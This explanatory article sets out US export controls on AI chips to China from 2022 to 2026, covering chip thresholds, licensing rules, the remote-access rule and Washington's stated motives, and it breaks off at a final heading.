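# US export controls on AI chips and China's part in international AI governance

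## What are AI chips, export controls and international AI commitments?

US export controls on AI chips restrict the sale to China of the most powerful AI processors and the means to make them. Joe Biden's administration introduced them in October 2022, and Donald Trump's second administration has kept them in altered form. An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as Nvidia's H100 or the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. Over the same period, governments have begun to negotiate international rules for AI. The United States and China lead the field, so rules that bound only one of them would not cover much of the technology. Researchers disagree about how the chip controls affect China's willingness to accept such rules.

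### What the chips do

An AI chip does enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, which suits it to training and running AI models (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). An ordinary processor works through a varied list of instructions a few at a time. The design of AI chips comes from video games, where a computer repeats much the same calculation for every point on the screen. Nvidia's founders set out in 1993 to make graphics chips for PC games. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph, and Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI.

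A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer has it predict the next word in a text, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, repeating this over trillions of words. When the trained model is run, the parameters stay fixed, and chips use them to compute an answer one word at a time.

Both jobs consume compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running AI models. Engineers use a rule of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running takes about two per parameter for each token of the answer. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens of training text:

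6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so one chip would need about 475 years to train this model, and 10,000 chips would need about 17 days. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on one chip. But a service that gives a billion such answers a day uses as much compute every month as the training run did. A firm with a tenth of the chips can train the same model in ten times the time, though chips being used for training cannot serve customers.

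The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, attributes AI progress to better algorithms and larger datasets as well as more computing power, according to a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The summary also describes exponential growth in computing power since 2012. Developers have more recently found that a trained model gives better answers if it calculates for longer before replying, so running models now competes with training for the same chips.

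### Who makes them

No single country makes an AI chip from start to finish. The leading designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, are American. They send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the processing circuits onto silicon wafers. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimates that TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips.

Those circuits are useful only if data reaches them fast enough. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, supplies that data. Only three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, this memory made up about two-thirds of what the four American designers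 spent on components.

Chip factories depend on other companies for their tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. Japanese firms supply other essential equipment. American companies are also strong in chipmaking machines and in design software, where Cadence and Synopsys dominate.

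The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign firms make with US technology or equipment, even if the goods never enter the United States. For example, if a Korean factory makes memory chips with American machines, the rule can cover those chips, and the factory's owner then needs a US licence to sell them to a Chinese buyer. A company that ignores the rule risks US penalties and the loss of tools it cannot easily replace.

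China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the South Korean company Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December of that year alone. New US controls then nearly closed the Chinese market. The memory makers still had enough customers because American chip designers were buying more, and they took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025.

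Other allied firms may find it harder to replace lost Chinese sales, and US law does not cover every chipmaking machine, so Washington also has to persuade allied governments to cooperate. In 2023 it convinced Japan to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment, despite worries in Tokyo about provoking Beijing and hurting Japanese firms with many Chinese customers. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot slow China much without such help and should offset the costs to its allies.

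### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, BIS keeps a list of controlled items and can require a licence to export them from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The seller applies for the licence by describing the product, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS decides with other government agencies.

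Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse an application by default unless the applicant shows why the sale deserves an exception. This is not formally a ban, but it often works like one. Under case-by-case review, there is no default answer, and officials weigh each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) also described a presumption of approval for certain goods going to civilian users in China for civilian purposes.

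Changing how licence applications are reviewed can matter as much as changing which goods need a licence. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include enough supply for American customers. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when denial is not the default. The presumption of denial remained for other export routes. For example, a Chinese company that orders H200s from the United States can get case-by-case review if the chips are for a data centre in Shanghai, but not if they are for one in Malaysia.

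Two other features of the system affect any bargain over chips. First, the 2018 law lets BIS change its rules without advance notice or public comment, so Washington can loosen or tighten access quickly, and Chinese buyers cannot count on current terms. Second, a licence permits sales but does not guarantee orders. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was defending the administration's policy, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

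Licensing used to concern only where a chip went. Since November 2026 it has also covered some remote access, which means using a chip in another country's data centre over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, notes that the requirement still applies to the chips after the first sale and can bind a later owner who had no part in that sale.

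### Four levels of commitment

International commitments on AI vary widely in what they demand of a government, and can be sorted into four levels from least to most demanding.

A **joint statement** is the least demanding kind of international commitment. One example is a US-led declaration on military AI, whose supporters promise to keep the technology within international law and to prioritize human oversight. Nobody checks whether they keep these promises. Camp and Bachman (2025) count 55 endorsing states in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories.

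A **regular dialogue** requires more, since officials have to prepare positions and keep meeting. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Washington calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". An earlier attempt shows that continuing the talks is the hard part. American and Chinese officials held their first formal AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and nearly a year later, Camp and Bachman wrote, the new Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue them.

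An **agreed procedure or rule of conduct** commits a government to act in a set way in a certain situation, but it is worth little more than a joint statement until someone writes down how it will work. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, which Camp and Bachman consider the most significant result of a modest process. Trump and Xi went further at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Bessent, in AsiaOne, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Bessent presented this as one of the achievements of Trump's trip. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

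The most demanding level is a **verified limit on AI development**. Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. No state has yet accepted such a limit on AI, but there is an example in nuclear arms control. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles and to visit its bases at short notice, and each kept a permanent inspection post at the gate of a missile plant on the other's territory. An AI equivalent might cap the compute used in a single training run and let foreign inspectors into data centres to confirm it. A government that signed would give up some freedom of action and some secrecy.

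### Three claims about the controls

Three claims compete over how the chip controls affect China's part in all this.

1. The controls make China less willing to commit, because Beijing comes to see American proposals for AI rules as one more way of holding it back.
2. The pressure makes China more willing to commit, because a country that is falling behind gains more from rules that also bind the leader.
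3. Washington can trade access to chips for Chinese commitments, because China wants the chips and the United States can withhold them.

The first two contradict each other only if they concern the same commitment at the same time. The third is compatible with either, but it requires controls to be in place, because otherwise Washington has nothing to offer.

Much of the argument about whether China "participates" in AI governance is confused because the word has several meanings. It can mean attending a meeting, signing an agreement, complying with it, or accepting a limit on China's own AI development. A government can attend meetings for years without coming close to accepting such a limit. Chinese officials attended a meeting in Geneva in 2024, when the chip controls had been in force for well over a year. Their attendance is good evidence against the claim that the controls keep China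 out of talks, but it is hardly evidence of whether China would let inspectors into its data centres.

The claims also tend to suit different meanings of participation. The second is most interesting as a claim about limits, because few governments need much pressure to send a delegation. The third makes most sense for conduct that Washington can check, since an American president would struggle to defend at home a deal that gave up a technological advantage for a signature alone. The first can apply to any of the four meanings, and its supporters do not always say which they mean. Some of the evidence people cite on it does not concern participation in any sense. In July, for example, Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. That is a forecast about industry. If China made all its own chips,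 it might still sign an AI agreement, or it might refuse one for reasons unrelated to chips.

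## What do the US controls cover, and how have they changed?

The US controls cover AI chips, the memory and machines needed to make them, a list of named companies and, since November 2026, chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. BIS has rewritten the rules repeatedly since October 2022. Most of the early changes closed gaps that chip designers or buyers had found. Since 2025 policy has been less steady, with bans and reversals sometimes only a few months apart.

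### How the rules measure a chip

US export rules sort goods into numbered classifications. AI chips fall under 3A090, and a seller needs a licence or a specific exception to send one to China. A companion classification, 4A090, covers servers and other computers that contain these chips.

Two numbers decide whether a chip belongs in 3A090. Total processing performance (TPP) measures its speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

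MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Nvidia already counts them separately in its data sheets, so an Nvidia chip's TPP is its advertised peak multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. TPP uses the peak for ordinary "dense" calculation. Nvidia often prints a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros.

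The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of about 15,800, so a designer can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at another precision.

Performance density measures how much speed the designer has packed into each square millimetre of silicon:

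performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in mm²

If the controls limited only speed, designers could avoid them by selling several small chips in place of one large one. Three hypothetical chips with a TPP of 2,000 each would together reach 6,000, above the main limit of 4,800, although each is far below it. The controls therefore also cover performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. If each small chip measured 300 square millimetres, its density would be 6.7, which is high enough for it to be controlled. Designers cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon, because only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.

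The thresholds date from October 2023. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table.

| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Washington most wants to keep 3A090.a chips from China. For 3A090.b chips, BIS created an exception under which the exporter notifies the bureau before shipping, and the bureau either allows the sale or requires a licence application. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside 3A090 unless their TPP reaches 4,800, so most gaming cards are not covered.

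### Four Nvidia chips

The October 2022 rule instead controlled a chip if its speed multiplied by its bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the second condition because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips must constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, just met both thresholds, at 4,992 and 600. The newer H100 far exceeded them.

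The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. For the Chinese market, it made the H800, which had the same processor as the H100 but slower links between chips (400 gigabytes a second instead of 900). Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence, even though its processing speed was more than three times the rule's threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old test with simpler ones. The speed of the links between chips no longer mattered, and any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence. That included the H800, which has a TPP of about 15,800.

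Nvidia then reduced the speed of the processor itself. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below 2,400, the lowest TPP at which a chip of its density is controlled. The last row of the table also sets a performance density limit of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. If the H20 has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, its performance density is 2.9, which is below that limit. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to fit the rule.

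| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | controlled | controlled |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | free | controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | free | free |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | controlled | controlled |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed, but its memory is faster. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but fairly good for running them. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed, and BIS did not add a measure of it to the terms for chip sales until January 2026. The H200 is an H100 processor with more and faster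 memory. Its TPP is the same as the H100's, and both versions of the test covered it.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries from which buyers might pass chips on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve sales to most of these countries, except to any buyer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company was headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. This group is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. From 17 November 2023, a Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the controls by buying chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied to Chinese companies' units anywhere in the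 world.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 sets of comments on the first rule. One commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. Others asked for more time before new rules take effect. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts, and it has mostly given short notice since then.

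### Machines, memory and named companies

China could escape the limits on chips by making its own, so BIS also restricts the means of production. The October 2022 rule put certain chipmaking machines under control and added a catch-all. A supplier that knows a Chinese factory makes advanced chips needs a licence to send it almost anything under US jurisdiction, down to spare parts. Three kinds of chip count as advanced:

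- logic chips of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or with three-dimensional transistors
- flash memory with at least 128 layers
- working memory with features of 18 nanometres or less

The rule covers people as well. American citizens and residents need permission to help such a factory, even if no American goods are involved.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) made the next large expansion in December 2024, during the Biden administration's last weeks. It added 24 types of chipmaking machine and three types of software to the controls. It also created a classification for high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c, which covers stacks that deliver more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every stack in production at the time exceeded that threshold. Suppliers had until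 31 December to comply, which helps to explain why Samsung shipped so many stacks to China that month. Memory already mounted beside a processor does not count separately, so every H20 sold in China still carried 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

The same package extended the foreign direct product rule, which BIS had used since 2022 to stop factories such as TSMC's from making restricted AI chips for Chinese designers. The December 2024 version also covers machines made abroad that contain chips produced with US technology. Equipment from Japan and the Netherlands is exempt because those governments have their own controls. The US could apply the rule to much of that equipment, but has so far preferred to negotiate.

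BIS can also restrict sales to particular customers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government regards as a threat to its security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to supply them, often for goods that any other Chinese company can buy freely. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and BIS added 140 more names in December 2024, most of them connected with China's chip industry. A listed company can get around the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary with a different name.

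BIS tried to deal with this in September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Sellers would have had to trace the shareholders of thousands of Chinese customers. A month later, Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea, and BIS suspended the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was due to expire shortly before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Of the rules described here, this is the clearest case of the US trading an export control for something it wanted from China, though the deal was about trade and did not involve AI safety.

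### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's overview, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), describes them as part of a series of new measures that continued into the first days of Trump's second term.

One rule was aimed at chip factories, because a Chinese designer could use a front company to order AI chips from a foreign factory and describe them as something harmless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a restricted AI chip. When it later extended a deadline in the scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that a factory can overcome this presumption if the designer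 is approved, if an approved company packages the chip, or if the designer meets certain criteria and so counts as authorised.

The other rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have set licensing terms for AI chips worldwide. It divided countries into three tiers: close allies could buy almost freely, China and the rest of Group D:5 could buy nothing, and everyone else had a quota. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 high-end processors. A government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances. This was conditional access, meaning that a country gets chips only if it accepts and keeps stated rules. The Biden administration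 designed it for countries such as India and Brazil, and China was not eligible.

The rule also included the first US export control on model weights, which are a trained model's parameters. This control applied only to the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Chipmakers and several allied governments objected, and days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters were unsure during that time which parts still applied, because some had only codified earlier guidance.

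### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, which it can do for a single company without publishing a new rule. The letter covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed, the two respects in which the H20 was as good as an H100 or better. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

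The ban lasted three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales to China in return. The legal basis for this arrangement was weak, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS from charging a fee for a licence application. At the end of August Nvidia told its investors that the government had not yet published any regulation implementing the payment.

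Between April and August, the same chip went from legal to banned for Chinese buyers, then became legal again subject to a payment. The TPP thresholds did not change during this period.

### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China. The government's share rose to 25 per cent, and its legal basis became sounder. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, and the export terms require a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go on to China. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) explains that the United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they enter the country for testing. The payment is therefore an import duty, which the Constitution allows.

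The January 2026 rule that moved these chips to case-by-case review applies only to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well under both limits, at 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gives as an example, is only just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900, and has a memory speed of about 6,000. Nvidia's next generation does not qualify, since a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

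The seller also has to meet a long list of conditions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out in the rule:

- **Volume.** The total computing power of a chip model sold to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received since that model went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States checks a sample from every shipment and confirms its specifications. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, and the easier review then stops for every exporter that uses it until the exporter finds another.
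- **Military use.** The seller confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that no such user will get remote access to them.
- **Cloud customers.** If the Chinese buyer plans to rent out the chips, the seller must give BIS a list of intended users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The buyer may not pass models trained on the chips to anyone whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

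The last condition is unusual because it applies to what the chip is used to produce. A company in Shanghai that trains a model on licensed H200s has an obligation to a US agency whenever it wants to give the model's weights to a new partner. It is hard to see how BIS would detect a breach.

None of the terms concerns the safety of the buyer's AI systems, so a Chinese laboratory can qualify without testing its models for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. But the rule shows that BIS is willing to set detailed conditions on how Chinese customers use chips, which a government would need to do if it wanted to trade access for safety commitments. Putting safety conditions on the application form that Nvidia completes would not be enough, because the government would also have to persuade Beijing to accept them.

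### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could not buy an H100 for its subsidiary in Malaysia, but it could rent ten thousand of them from a Malaysian data-centre owner. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

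The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ends this. It took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately but is open to public comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. That origin is unusual, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

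The central provision requires a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller cannot escape the requirement by not asking. BIS will judge applications case by case.

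"Significant" means more than 12 million in combined TPP. An H100 or H200 has about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 758 of these chips. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s trained a model with 100 billion parameters in 17 days. Training the same model with 758 would take between seven and eight months. A Chinese firm that stays below the limit can still train a respectable model, but the limit is very small for a large developer. The middle-tier quota under the diffusion rule was about 66 times as large, though it applied to a whole country.

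The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones, meaning sites that share work over a network and function as a whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several linked buildings. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H200s to Chinese customers exceed it, with a combined TPP of about 12.6 million. This provision does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

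The requirement also applies if an owner's plans for the chips change. Suppose a data centre in Norway imports 2,000 H200s for European customers and a year later decides to rent 1,000 of them to a firm in Hangzhou. The owner then needs a US licence, even if the chips have not moved. Foreign companies can normally ignore US export rules when a product has little enough American content, but this exception does not apply to these chips. An American chip remains controlled after someone builds it into a foreign server.

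The rule restricts the chip because of what its owner will do with it, without declaring that renting out compute is an export. This lets BIS keep part of its old position. BIS calls the restriction a "logical extension" of the existing controls on sales to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese customers as significant but contestable. The firm has a professional interest in such doubts because it advises companies that the rule affects, but the 2009 and 2014 opinions give those doubts some basis.

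**Commercial recommender systems**, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed, do not need a data-centre licence. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion is a considerable concession to Chinese internet companies with customers abroad. It is also hard to apply, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model, and the data-centre owner will have to know which a tenant is doing.

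Exporters now also need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, which means chips ending up with a forbidden buyer. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export system.

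Companies headquartered in the United States do not need this licence for their own data centres in the five countries if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The American company still needs the data-centre licence if it rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese customer.

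The rule also gives factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip. This change concerns designers that are based, or have parent companies, in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. It kept the expansion of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so that rule can still apply to chips going to any country.

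Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This mainly threatens their next delivery of chips, since US customs cannot reach the chips they already have. Certain shipments already in transit when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

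How much the rule restricts China will depend on how BIS handles licences. It could cut Chinese firms off from foreign data centres or let most of the business continue under supervision. Because the rule is interim, BIS can also change the 12 million threshold after the comment period.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills in Congress would make it harder for a president to relax the controls. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require AI chips to carry a mechanism that confirms their location after export. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. The Senate included it in its annual defence bill in 2025, but the final law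 did not, although the January 2026 terms for the H200 contain a similar condition. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS express power to regulate the use of controlled chips over a network, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Such a law would give the November 2026 rule a firmer legal basis.

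## Why does Washington restrict these chips?

US officials have given different reasons for the controls at different times. In 2022 they spoke mainly about China's armed forces, weapons designers and police, and in 2023 they added concerns about the most capable AI models. Since 2025 the Trump administration has also cited the market position of American chipmakers and its trade negotiations.

### Weapons, armed forces and police

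In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China's armed forces use advanced chips and supercomputers to plan and decide faster, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It said weapons designers also use this hardware to model nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau also objected to AI surveillance tools that track Chinese citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

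Most of the specific cases in the rule concern supercomputers. The rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS had listed four of them in 2015 over supercomputers that it believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. It added five more in 2019 for work on the fastest class of supercomputer and for military ties, and another seven in 2021 for supporting China's military or its weapons programmes. All these listings came before ChatGPT, and none is evidence about language models.

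In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the rule, Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the bureau aimed to keep technologies with military applications from China's military, intelligence and security services. But the Chinese government has a policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between the armed forces and civilian research and industry. Some older US controls applied only if a seller knew that a product would serve a forbidden purpose. BIS argued that fusion makes this harder to know, so it restricted the chips for every buyer in China, not just military ones.

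The October 2023 rule focused more on AI itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, could help design weapons and speed up military decisions. It also expected them to be useful for unmanned combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks. This extended the concern to any company that could train such a model, even one with no military customers.

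### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks before the first rule. He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for export controls and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

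On a sliding scale, the limit rises as American chips improve, so China can always buy chips that are a few years old. If the limit is fixed, each new American generation widens the gap between what US and Chinese customers can buy. The TPP thresholds have worked as a fixed limit since October 2023.

Sullivan also saw the controls as a weapon that could "impose costs on adversaries" and weaken their forces over time. He said that restrictions on Russia had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He did not suggest giving up the American lead in exchange for anything.

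The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not repeat Sullivan's wording in its reasons for the 2022 rule. A year later, one commenter quoted it and doubted that the United States could keep such a lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. BIS replied that the controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described, and justified them by the speed of advances that China could use for sensitive military purposes and human rights abuses.

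### Security, sales and trade under Trump

The Trump administration gave a security reason for stopping sales of the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

Officials explained the policy differently in July, when they let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software written for them. He stressed that Nvidia would not sell China its best chips. He also connected the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China had put under export licensing that April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks in Geneva and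 London.

These explanations are hard to reconcile with the one from April. Either the H20 was a serious military risk and Washington gave up some security in exchange for magnets, or it wasn't and the ban was mainly useful as leverage. Bessent may also have been making a retreat look planned, since he described the controls this way only after the administration had decided to lift them.

By January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made selling chips part of its security argument. In its rule on the H200, BIS cited the need to maintain US "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head under Trump, said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sullivan had also wanted the US to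 lead, but he meant to protect that lead by withholding chips.

The H200 decision moved policy partway back to a sliding scale. In late 2023, an H100 had nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China. A B200, from the generation BIS still withholds, has a little over twice the TPP of an H200.

The administration was still divided in November 2026. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had approved new curbs three times and that Lutnick had held them up. Days later BIS issued the remote-access rule. Bessent, whose department had helped write it, did not want to go much further. After Congress released information about Nvidia and AMD sales that the Commerce Department had approved, he said no further restrictions on Nvidia chip exports were needed, according to the Associated Press'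 *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that many lawmakers and policymakers consider the controls too weak and full of loopholes. Critics have also asked whether Lutnick's ties to Chinese companies and his friendship with Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang led to lax oversight of chip sales, according to *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (CBS News, 2026).

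### Was an AI agreement ever the aim?

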